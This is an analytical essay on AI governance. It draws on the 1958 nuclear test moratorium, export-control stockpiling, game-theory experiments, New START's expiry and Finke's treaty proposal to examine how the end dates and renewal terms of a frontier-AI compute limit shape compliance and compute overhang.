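On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. The United States was about to begin Operation Hardtack, a test series in the Pacific. *Battlefield of the Cold War*, the Department of Energy's history of the Nevada test site, describes how that series grew. President Eisenhower wanted fewer tests, and by November 1957 planners had cut the list from 25 to 22. By late January, new requests, mainly for the Polaris missile, had brought it back to 25. The laboratories and the military then realised that this might be their last chance to test, so they added more, and Hardtack ended with 35 tests.

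On August 22 Eisenhower announced that a one-year American moratorium on nuclear tests would begin ten weeks later, on October 31, together with talks on a test ban. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, first asked to carry out nine weapons tests and seven safety tests in Nevada. Its chairman went back to the president five more times, and crews ended up firing 19 full-scale tests and 18 safety tests in fifty days, including four on October 22 and four on October 30. On October 31 they hung a final device from a balloon, waited all day for better weather and gave up at midnight.

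The Soviet Union also hurried to test. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had accepted the date for talks but not a moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Soviet tests resumed on September 20 and continued until November 3, a few days into the American pause.

The approaching deadline explains only part of the increase in tests in 1958. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* also points to an arms race that was already accelerating. American tests rose by 78 percent from 1956 to 1957, and the same percentage rise the next year would have brought them to 57, but the actual number was 77. The same calculation for the Soviet Union gives 28 tests, but the actual number was 34. By this crude estimate, the deadline added about 20 American tests and 6 Soviet ones.

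Those extra tests also made the pause easier to bear. The physicist Edward Teller told Eisenhower that Hardtack had improved weapons by a factor of two to five, and the laboratories had enough data to keep their scientists busy for at least a year or two.

Preparations for testing continued throughout the moratorium. The Commission tried to keep the Nevada site ready to resume full-scale tests within ninety days, and contractors dug new tunnels and shafts. Los Alamos also ran 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields, and Eisenhower ruled that these experiments were not weapons tests. Readiness for atmospheric tests declined much further. According to the foreword to Ogle, the United States dismantled most of its testing infrastructure, although the work in Nevada suggests that this was less true underground.

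The formal American commitment expired at the end of 1959, with the talks stuck over inspection. Eisenhower declared the United States free to test but promised to give notice first. A few days later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khrushchev pledged not to test unless Western nations did. For its last twenty months, the pause rested on these two statements, and each leader could withdraw his own. France had made no such pledge and began testing in February 1960.

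At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and on September 1 it exploded the first device. The Department of Energy counts 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, while the foreword to Ogle's book counts 45 in 65 days. Their combined yield exceeded that of all earlier test series by all countries. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an American intelligence estimate from that month, concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months in case it chose to resume, and had probably decided to do so in late July. It cited military pressure for new tests, especially for missile defence, and the confrontation over Berlin. In the spring, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first, and President Kennedy did allow preliminary planning in June.

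The United States answered the Soviet resumption with a small underground test on September 15, but Kennedy did not approve an atmospheric series in the Pacific until March 1962. That year the United States carried out 96 tests, its highest annual total. The Nuclear Weapon Archive links the record to the Soviet resumption and to the prospect of a permanent ban on atmospheric tests, which followed in 1963.

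Between 1958 and 1962, the two superpowers carried out 355 nuclear tests. They would have carried out 240 at the 1957 rate and 555 at the 1958 rate. Whether the moratorium reduced testing depends on which rate would have continued without it.

The moratorium is weak evidence about how a binding limit would end, because it consisted of separate declarations, with no common text and no inspectors who might have noticed the Soviet preparations. It is better evidence about how a binding limit would start, because the laboratories hurried when they expected testing to stop, and a binding treaty would have strengthened that expectation. But it shows only a rush to finish work before a deadline, not a rush to earn a larger allowance, because the limit was zero for everyone.

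The American moratorium was also a standstill, a freeze that holds while negotiators talk. Eisenhower announced it ten weeks in advance, and most of the Nevada tests took place in that interval. An immediate standstill would have left no time for them, but it could still have failed if the talks dragged on, because a freeze favors whoever is ahead. Eisenhower's science advisers supported a ban partly because it would "freeze the edge" that the United States held. Such an advantage gives the leader little reason to finish the talks and the follower a reason to leave them. The halt on new training at the start of the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the same weakness.

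### Chip orders ahead of export controls

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought AI hardware early because they expected the United States to restrict their access to it. One clear example is the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia made less powerful so that it could sell it in China under US rules. *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA, reports that the three companies began preparing for a ban in 2024. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The orders were worth more than $12 billion, but Nvidia had delivered only several billion dollars' worth when the United States began requiring export licences in April. Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, puts Chinese orders for the first three months of 2025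 at $16 billion or more.

Another explanation is that DeepSeek's cheap models had increased demand for chips to run them (Fortune, 2025). Both causes probably contributed, but the published figures do not separate them. A Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that every major technology company had been stockpiling because the industry expected the ban.

Chinese imports of chipmaking machinery show a similar pattern. They rose by 14 percent in 2023, to almost $40 billion (Tsui 2024, *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*), while China's total imports fell by 5.5 percent (Evertiq, *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*). In October, when Washington tightened its rules, machinery imports reached $4.3 billion, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, Cao reported in the South China Morning Post. The economist Sander Tordoir attributes a surge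 in purchases from the Netherlands to Chinese firms buying machines from ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, before controls began (Centre for European Reform, *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*).

The rush continued in 2024. In the first seven months, China's imports of chipmaking machinery rose by 44 percent to $25.9 billion, according to Mobile World Live. That figure exaggerates the change, because imports had been unusually low in the same months of 2023. Compared with 2022, the increase was 20 percent. China also wants to make its own chips, so it would probably have bought much of the machinery anyway.

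One remedy is to apply a rule immediately. According to Fortune (2023), Chinese companies had already ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024 when American officials told Nvidia in October 2023 that new restrictions took effect at once. An immediate rule could block chips that Nvidia had not yet shipped, but it could not affect those already in China. In 2025 many large Chinese models still depended on older, more powerful Nvidia chips that companies had bought before the restrictions.

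States can do something similar through provisional application, which means observing a treaty before it enters into force. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Provisional application does not help if the rush happens during long public talks before signature. Provisional application may also begin before inspectors are ready, in which case neither side can confirm the other's restraint.

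Companies may rush less before an agreed limit than they did in the export-control cases. A country that faces a rival's export controls gets nothing in return for complying, and its companies can go on using what they have stockpiled. An agreed limit could count those stocks against an allowance. Each government would also want its rival to comply, which gives it a reason to restrain its own companies. China has tried such restraint for its own purposes. In January 2026 Beijing asked some companies to halt orders for the H200, another advanced Nvidia chip, to discourage stockpiling while it decided whether to allow purchases, according to a report by The Information cited by RTÉ.

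In other respects, an agreed limit could cause a larger rush than a sudden change in export rules. American and Chinese companies would both have reason to buy chips early, and long negotiations would give them more warning. But they would be competing for the output of the same few chip factories, which could not expand much in a few months.

### When an expected limit discourages investment

Climate economists have studied a similar problem, called the green paradox. If owners of oil expect a future carbon tax, they may sell more before it starts, so announcing the tax can increase emissions in the meantime.

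Suppose competing owners have 100 barrels to sell over two years, and the price each year is 100 minus the number sold. Ignoring interest, they sell 50 barrels a year at a price of 50. If the government announces a tax of 20 a barrel for the second year, the owners move sales into the first year until they earn the same from a barrel in either year. They sell 60 barrels in the first year at a price of 40, and 40 in the second at a price of 60, which leaves them 40 a barrel after tax.

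*Announcing climate policy* shows that the effect can occur even if fossil fuels are not scarce, because households adjust their saving before the tax to keep consumption steady. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024) studied Waxman-Markey, an American climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010, and found that oil futures fell when its odds of passing rose in a prediction market. This fits the theory, although a fall in prices does not by itself show that emissions rose. Schneider, in *Climate policy, resource owners’ anticipations and the green paradox*, considers the anticipation effect too large for policymakers to ignore but describes the evidence as conflicting.

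An expected limit can also discourage investment. *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies* used two models of energy and the economy to compare the early sale of fossil fuels with investors' withdrawal from assets that would lose value. The withdrawal had the larger effect when investors expected strong policies.

Both effects could appear in AI. A training run is like the oil, because a developer benefits from finishing it before the limit starts. A new data centre is more like a power station, because it takes time to build and must earn back its cost over years. If companies expect a long, credible limit that would leave new chips idle, they may build fewer data centres while rushing to finish training runs on the chips they have. If the limit is short, they have less reason to cut back on building. In the earlier example, countries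 would still make ordinary purchases even under the stricter baseline if they could store the extra chips and expected each to be worth more than 2 points after the treaty expired.

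## What a known end date does, and what renewal terms change

A government that breaks a limit loses the restraint its rival would otherwise have shown in later years. When nobody can enforce the limit, the prospect of that loss is a large part of why governments comply. As the end date approaches, there are fewer years of restraint left to lose, and in the last year there are none. A known end date can therefore weaken a limit well before the date arrives.

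### Reasoning back from the last year

In this example, two countries face the first prisoner's dilemma above once a year. Each gets 60 points for the year if both hold back and 50 if both race. If only one races, it gets 66 and the other gets 34. The countries sign a five-year limit. At the end of each year, each learns what the other did, and the only penalty for racing is that the other races from then on.

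In year 5, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. Both can foresee this in year 4, and nothing they do then will change it, so the same calculation leads them to race in year 4 too. The argument repeats for years 3, 2 and 1, and the limit collapses on its first day. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Each country gets 250 points over the five years instead of 300.

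The temptation to race can also spread back one year at a time, which doesn't require governments to reason all the way back from the final year at once. Few people expect them to do that. Suppose country 1 expects country 2 to hold back for four years and race in the fifth. If country 1 does the same, it gets 290 points. If it starts a year earlier, it gets 296, because it gains 6 points in year 4 and both would have raced in year 5 anyway. If country 2 expects this, it does better to start in year 3.

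If the United States and China will both race once a limit expires, threatening to race in response to a violation won't deter either from breaking the limit in its last year. They would still deal with each other after that date, but each needs something else to lose by breaking the limit, such as trade or a renewal of the limit.

### When restraint can survive a deadline

The collapse depends on the last year having only one stable outcome. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proved that, under weak conditions, players of a long enough game can sustain an average payoff close to any feasible one that leaves each player better off than it could guarantee itself alone. The prisoner's dilemma fails those conditions because its final round has a single stable outcome. If the final round has a better and a worse stable outcome, players can use them as reward and punishment for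 earlier conduct. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) established exactly when players can sustain such payoffs.

Suppose each country can also scramble, which means racing while sabotaging its rival. If both scramble, each gets 30 points. If one scrambles while the other only races, the scrambler gets 45 and the racer gets 20. So neither country gains by switching alone when both are racing or both are scrambling. Against a rival that holds back, a country gets fewer points by scrambling than by racing. The countries agree to hold back for four years, then race in the fifth if both have complied and scramble if either has cheated. A country that cheats in year 4 gains 6 points but loses 20 in year 5, when both scramble instead of racing. Both therefore hold back for all four years, and each gets 290 points over the five years.

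The threat is hard to carry out. After a breach, both countries would do better to forgive it and race for 50 points each than to scramble for 30, and nothing stops them from renegotiating. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which arrangements survive renegotiation and found that, as the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs shrink to a single point or to a range in which neither player can gain unless the other loses. This suggests that a punishment should benefit the victim, who then has no reason to bargain it away. An AI treaty could, for example, give a state caught cheating a smaller compute allowance in the next agreement and give its rival the difference.

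Uncertainty about how a rival will behave can also help keep a limit in place. Suppose each country is either a racer, which races from the first day, or a matcher, which holds back until the other side races and then races for good. Over five years, a matcher earns 300 points against another matcher and 234 against a racer, while a racer earns 266 against a matcher and 250 against another racer. Matching is therefore the better plan if the chance of facing a matcher is above 32 percent. That threshold falls as the limit gets longer. Compared with both sides racing from the start, a matcher facing a racer loses 16 points only once, while two matchers gain 10 points each every year.

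| Length of the limit | Chance of facing a matcher that makes matching worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 80 percent |
| 5 years | 32 percent |
| 10 years | 16 percent |

A country whose rival matches its behaviour could do slightly better by holding back until the final year and racing only then. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that uncertainty about what the other player wants or can do may explain why people cooperate in games with a known end. Even a player willing to cheat has reason to match the other's behaviour for most of the game, because the other player then keeps cooperating.

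If nobody knows the end date, backward induction has no final year to start from. Suppose the limit has the same chance each year of lasting another year. A country that races gains 6 points now and loses 10 in every later year that the limit would have lasted. It should hold back if the chance of continuing is at least 37.5 percent, or an average length of 1.6 years. A limit that both sides expect to be short can therefore hold where one with a fixed five-year term would collapse. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that very slight doubt about the number of rounds is enough for cooperation, provided the number is no longer common knowledge, meaning something that both players know, know that the other knows, and so on.

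This favours limits that end when a condition is met, such as the halt Scher and colleagues propose, over limits that end on a set date. But a condition gives less protection the closer it is to being met. If laboratories can see that the required safety research will be finished within a year, they know the end date almost as well as if it were written in the treaty.

### What students do when they know the last round

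In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó directly tested the difference between fixed and uncertain endings. He had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money on computers. No two players met in more than one match. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match went on. In the other half, players knew the number of rounds beforehand, and Dal Bó chose those numbers so that the average length was the same. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in matches of four rounds. It covers only matches four to ten, because the first three were in effect practice.

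| Round | Random end, four rounds on average | Fixed end after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 35 |
| 2 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 39 | 19 |
| 4 | 35 | 11 |

In the last round of the fixed version, players cooperated about as rarely as those who met for only one round. They also cooperated less in the first round than players in the die version, even though both groups could expect the same number of rounds to come, so the known end affected them from the start. The difference grew as players gained experience. With a fixed end, cooperation over all four rounds fell from 32 percent in the first match to 21 percent in the tenth, but it did not decline this way with the die.

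An uncertain end made cooperation more common, but even with the die, fewer than half of the players cooperated in the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many experiments of this type and found that most people do not cooperate merely because cooperation is possible in theory. It becomes common only when it is a good choice even for a player who is quite unsure what the other will do.

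The same is true of games with a known end. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the temptation to cheat was either strong or weak. Most players played 30 games, each with a randomly drawn partner. The second column below shows the result of applying the earlier calculation about matchers and racers to the experiment's payoffs. The other columns give cooperation in games 16 to 30.

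| Version | Confidence needed to start by cooperating | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation, 4 rounds | 100 percent | 20 percent | 3 percent |
| Strong temptation, 8 rounds | 41 percent | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| Weak temptation, 4 rounds | 41 percent | 45 percent | 4 percent |
| Weak temptation, 8 rounds | 19 percent | 88 percent | 3 percent |

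Longer games seem to increase cooperation because they make it more valuable, rather than because players cannot reason back through so many rounds, as many researchers had supposed. To test the older explanation, Embrey and colleagues chose the two middle versions, which require the same confidence in the other player even though one is twice as long. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. A long treaty that offers each side little might therefore do no better than a short one that offers a lot.

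With practice, students learned to cooperate up to a chosen round and then stop, and they gradually chose earlier rounds. In the version most favourable to cooperation, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games. Embrey and colleagues then simulated 1,000 games with a model of how each student learned. In the simulations of that version, more than 80 percent still cooperated in the first round, while in the other three versions the overall cooperation rate soon fell below 10 percent.

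These experiments show that a known end discourages cooperation even when nothing else about the game changes. The size of the effect on governments is much less certain. A student in Dal Bó's experiment could gain about 12 cents by cheating once. Students also saw the other player's choice immediately and without error, but a government might take months to discover a breach. The students' cooperation unravelled as they replayed the game with new partners, whereas the United States and China would go through a given treaty only once.

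That last difference may not make governments more cooperative than experienced students, because governments employ people to think ahead for them. In an experiment by Kagel and McGee, which Embrey and colleagues describe, teams of two defected earlier than individuals did, although some cooperation survived. Laboratory payoffs also start afresh each round, whereas a state that began racing a few months before an AI limit expired would carry its head start into the open race that followed. The temptation to defect in the final months could therefore be greater than in any of these games.

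### The expiry of New START

New START, the last treaty to cap the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows how two governments behaved as a known end date approached. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in April 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two governments could extend it only once, by up to five years. They did so in 2021, and the treaty ended on February 5, 2026.

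Backward induction would predict cheating before that date. Both governments said they kept to the limits until the end, but they let verification lapse much earlier. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia also stopped the data exchanges that the treaty required, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). For the treaty's last three years, each side therefore had only the other's word and its own intelligence services to tell whether the other was keeping to the cap.

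In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after they expired if the United States did too. Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was violating, and said he wanted a better one that included China. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, and that Beijing refused to join. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said an extension would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed one. Russian officials answered that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

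The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks soon. Axios had reported that negotiators were discussing an informal agreement to observe the limits for at least six months, but Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said an extension could only be formal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described the reported arrangement more loosely, as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. They saw little agreement on what a new treaty should contain.

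Moscow and Washington did not agree on a successor in those six months. On August 5, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source saying that the two were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in further proposals. By October 20, Peskov was calling the situation "extremely dangerous" and talks urgent, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). Trump had said the day before that he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi.

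Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Trump told the others their countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), their declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but included no time frame or arms-control commitments.

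Both countries can now expand quickly if they choose. Fox News cites estimates that each has about 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. The treaty's own totals were lower because it counted each bomber as a single warhead. Each country could load some of its roughly 2,300 undeployed warheads onto existing missiles long before it could build new missiles. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on the United States' readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably had these undeployed warheads in mind, but his claim about American motives is an accusation by the other party to the dispute.

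Ten months is too short a time to judge whether the expiry has sped up the arms race. New missiles take years to build, both countries were modernising their forces before February, and China's growth would have influenced American plans with or without the treaty. The case is more informative about renewal. New START's only extension had been used up, so either government could be free of its limits without breaking the treaty or withdrawing from it. A government that preferred a different treaty could leave an offer unanswered.

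China's part in this suggests a problem for AI, though the comparison is an inference. Two states may agree to a limit when only they matter, and one may later refuse to renew it because a third has grown. A limit between the United States and China could fail the same way if a third country's laboratories came close to the frontier.

### Long terms, short terms and renegotiation

Negotiators choose how long a treaty lasts, and the experiments seem to support a long duration, because a violator then has more to lose. But the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that while a longer horizon makes an agreement easier to enforce, it also makes states bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

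Suppose two countries each earn 50 points a year while racing, and a treaty limiting frontier AI would give one of them 62 points a year and the other 58. Each wants the 62. A country that refuses the 58 and keeps racing loses 8 points a year, but if its rival eventually yields, it gains 4 points for every year of the treaty. It can therefore hold out for up to two and a half years over a five-year treaty, or ten years over a twenty-year one, without losing more than it would gain. Its rival can make the same calculation, so both may refuse for a long time.

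Applied to AI, Fearon's argument implies that demanding a very long limit could delay agreement until after the systems it was meant to hold back had arrived. A short first term might therefore be worth having even if it were harder to enforce.

Barbara Koremenos, who studies how states design treaties, gives a different reason for short terms. A state that doesn't know whether an agreement will turn out to favour it can accept a few years of bad luck more easily than a few decades. Suppose two countries each expect to gain 10 points a year from a limit, but a change in technology will mean that one gains 30 a year and the other loses 10. Neither knows which it will be. Under a twenty-year treaty the unlucky country would lose 200 points, and it might break the treaty rather than accept that. Under a five-year treaty it would lose 50 and could then insist on new terms.

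Uncertainty about AI is unusually large. A cap on training compute would hurt a country rich in chips more than one with better algorithms, and a single discovery could reverse their positions. If Koremenos's reasoning applies to AI, states should be more willing to sign a short limit than a long one, especially while they disagree about who is ahead.

*Climate Contracts* (2012), by the economist Bård Harstad, models countries that negotiate limits on emissions and also invest in clean technology. A country with good clean technology can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it to cut more in the next round of talks. Knowing this, each country invests less as renegotiation approaches. If agreements are short, the lost investment can leave everyone worse off than with no agreement at all.

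Suppose a clean power plant costs 13 points and saves its owner 4 points a year for five years. Without a treaty, or with a five-year one, the owner keeps all 20 points and builds it. If talks reopen after one year and the partners win half of the later savings, the owner keeps only 12 points and does not build it.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to clean technology is whatever makes restraint easier, which might include inspection equipment, methods that get more use out of existing models, or industries that do not depend on the newest ones. A government that had invested in these could live with a strict limit more easily, so its rival could reasonably demand one. A government that had prepared to race could threaten more convincingly to walk away. Frequent renegotiation could therefore shift investment towards preparing for a race. This is an inference from a climate model, and the strength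 of the effect would depend on how much of each side's investment the other could see.

A longer treaty with an adjustable ceiling might avoid some of these problems. Governments would revise the ceiling every year or two, and if they failed to agree, the old one would stay in force. Each revision would decide less than a new treaty would, so governments would have less reason to hold out. A government that had misjudged the technology could ask for relief without ending the limit. To prevent the fall in investment that Harstad describes, however, the treaty would have to fix some later ceilings in advance, which would make it less flexible.

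The states could also agree each year to extend a five-year limit by another year, so that five years always remained. If one state refused to extend it, the other would have years of warning, although strict backward induction implies that the limit would then collapse immediately. The behavior of the New York students suggests a slower breakdown, with restraint lasting for some years if it was valuable enough.

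### Finke's proposal

Finke's (2026) plan for an AI limit, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, deals mainly with how the limit should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a ceiling on training compute. Some countries might stay outside it, with a much smaller but not negligible ability to develop frontier AI. He also assumes that nobody can switch off another state's chips, so the main penalty for a violation is damage to the violator's reputation.

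The agreement would run for five years. In that time, the signatories would set up an organisation to propose the conditions under which the ceiling could rise. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. If the signatories could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

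Finke chooses this arrangement because each simpler one has a serious flaw. A date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it may arrive before development is safe. A condition based on safety research would track the danger better, but scientists don't yet agree on what would satisfy it. Finke illustrates the problem with a test by Zou and colleagues, in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its ceiling too soon.

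Postponing the choice of conditions gives researchers time to find better ones while the limit is already in force. It also lets states sign without settling the question that divides them most. They would then have to settle it in year 5, when the companies that want to resume training would have the strongest reason to press for weak conditions. The organisation could propose conditions but not impose them, which Finke defends as protection against rules that are too strict or too lax. Governments would probably refuse to sign if it could impose them.

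The plan is weakest when the signatories disagree. An extension needs agreement, so any state whose consent is required can end the limit by withholding consent. New START ended with an offer unanswered, and the government that did not answer broke no obligation. If Finke's agreement depends mainly on reputation, it would be safer to let the limit continue unless a state publicly gave notice. A state that wanted to race would then have to say so and take the blame.

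The two-year extension helps only if further extensions can follow. A single extension moves the last year from year 5 to year 7, and backward induction can start from there. Suppose instead that each two-year term might lead to another if both sides had complied. With the points used above, a country that raced in the last year of a term would gain 6 points but lose 10 for each later year of restraint that it forfeited. It should hold back if the chance of each further renewal is above about 23 percent, assuming that inspectors would discover the breach before the renewal vote.

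Finke bases the four months' notice on the time needed to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took around four months, while the fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt of power would take twelve. He wants the signatories to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders. Without such a country, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. Of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, a little over a quarter had shorter notice periods.

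A notice period short enough to let signatories respond to an outsider may be too short to protect them from each other. A government could prepare in secret, give notice, and start a large training run four months later, when its rival had barely begun to respond. It might not have to build anything, because the ceiling limits training runs but lets states accumulate chips. A longer notice period for withdrawals aimed at another signatory, and a shorter one for responding to an outsider, would address both dangers better, although states would argue about which applied.

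Omitting the clause would not remove the risk entirely. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal provision, but may do so after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances. He thinks a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could be such a change.

Finke also warns that developers who felt sure nobody would renew the agreement could spend its last months preparing to expand. Critics made a similar complaint about the expiry dates in the nuclear deal with Iran. Finke suggests that the treaty might have to restrict preparation too, but admits this would make it harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for a forbidden training run, but they would struggle to tell a data centre meant for customers from one meant for training after the limit ends, and engineers can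 plan a run without using any chips.

If companies were really unsure whether the limits would be renewed, they would do less of this preparation, since a company that expanded too early might be left with equipment it could not fully use. But as Finke points out, the end date also gives companies a date to focus their lobbying on. The more they had spent on preparing, the harder they would lobby against an extension.

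## Computing power that accumulates during a pause

A treaty that restricts only training would let companies keep buying chips, so they could do most of their preparation for the end of the limit openly. Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because of this buildup of computing power, known as a compute overhang, but researchers disagree about how much it would speed up progress afterwards.

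In *Cruxes for overhang*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests measuring the overhang in powers of ten. If a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and a laboratory has enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the overhang is two powers of ten, or a factor of 100.

### Whether progress resumes or catches up

Stein-Perlman compares two simple accounts of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause leaves capability three years behind where it would otherwise have been from then on. In the other, laboratories return to the underlying trend once they are free to. If capability normally rises by 10 points a year, and laboratories regain the trend within a year after a three-year pause ends, capability rises by 40 points in that year. He expects the truth to lie between the two accounts but does not know where.

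How much a stockpile of chips would help after a pause depends on how well laboratories can use it without the experience they would normally have gained along the way. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have been if a laboratory had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, chips were the main thing missing, and a stockpile would let laboratories catch up quickly. A stockpile would help less if the methods of 2018 would have wasted most of the compute. He thinks laboratories learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. New models also bring in revenue, investment, recruits, data and better research tools. A pause interrupts all of this, which makes a full return to the trend less likely.

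Computing power that accumulates during a pause speeds up progress only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it. Raising the limit gradually releases that computing power gradually, but an expiry date, a change of government or panic about a foreign rival could release all of it at once.

### The search for a precedent

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for a technology that stopped advancing because of an outside event while a crucial input kept improving, and then shot back up to its old trend. It examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies, and found no good example.

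The land speed record came closest. It stopped rising in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years. The record still fell slightly short of the prewar trend, then stalled again.

Optical cables match the expected pattern better, but they paused for a technical reason, because the next design needed three changes at once. Prohibition in the United States halted legal alcohol production from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper.

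The researcher suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. For example, when American scientists ended a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different sources, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that has stopped, and the workers are slow to return. Demand for the input may also fall, because AI is a major market for the processors it uses, whereas racing cars were never an important market for jet engines.

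The first reason is weak if a treaty ends because one side has broken it, since a government that fears its rival is unlikely to stop and write careful guidelines. AI would probably lose fewer investors and staff than a field with nothing to sell, because companies could keep earning money from existing models. A reader of AI Impacts also suggested that the bottleneck in many technologies is research into the technology itself, whereas in AI it might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause.

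The search gives good reason not to assume by default that progress would fully return to trend after a pause. It is weaker evidence that no rebound would occur, because none of its main examples involves rival states agreeing to halt a strategic technology while the technology's main input kept growing.

### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The size of the overhang depends on how many chips companies buy when they cannot use them for frontier training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a laboratory racing at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. A pause removes the largest of these uses, so companies would have less reason to buy chips unless they expected the pause to end soon or customers wanted much more computing.

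Government policy could matter more than the market. Plan A deliberately lets the world's stock of compute grow. According to Davidson, it would rise about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040.

Construction times also affect the overhang. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. If past growth continued, a laboratory would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects these delays to push that back to about 2035.

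Growth in compute may therefore slow even without a treaty. But data centres and factories take a long time to build, so the stock of compute would keep growing for some time after a pause began, as companies finished the ones they had already started. In a short pause, these earlier projects could affect the stock more than any fall in new ones.

### How fast progress resumes

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint by Li Gan, presents a model in which progress partly catches up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. Because research has diminishing returns, four times the compute makes it only twice as fast. Research capacity, the speed of research that the available compute allows, therefore doubles every year.

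AI also speeds up its own development. As in Gan's model of three racing laboratories, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the start.

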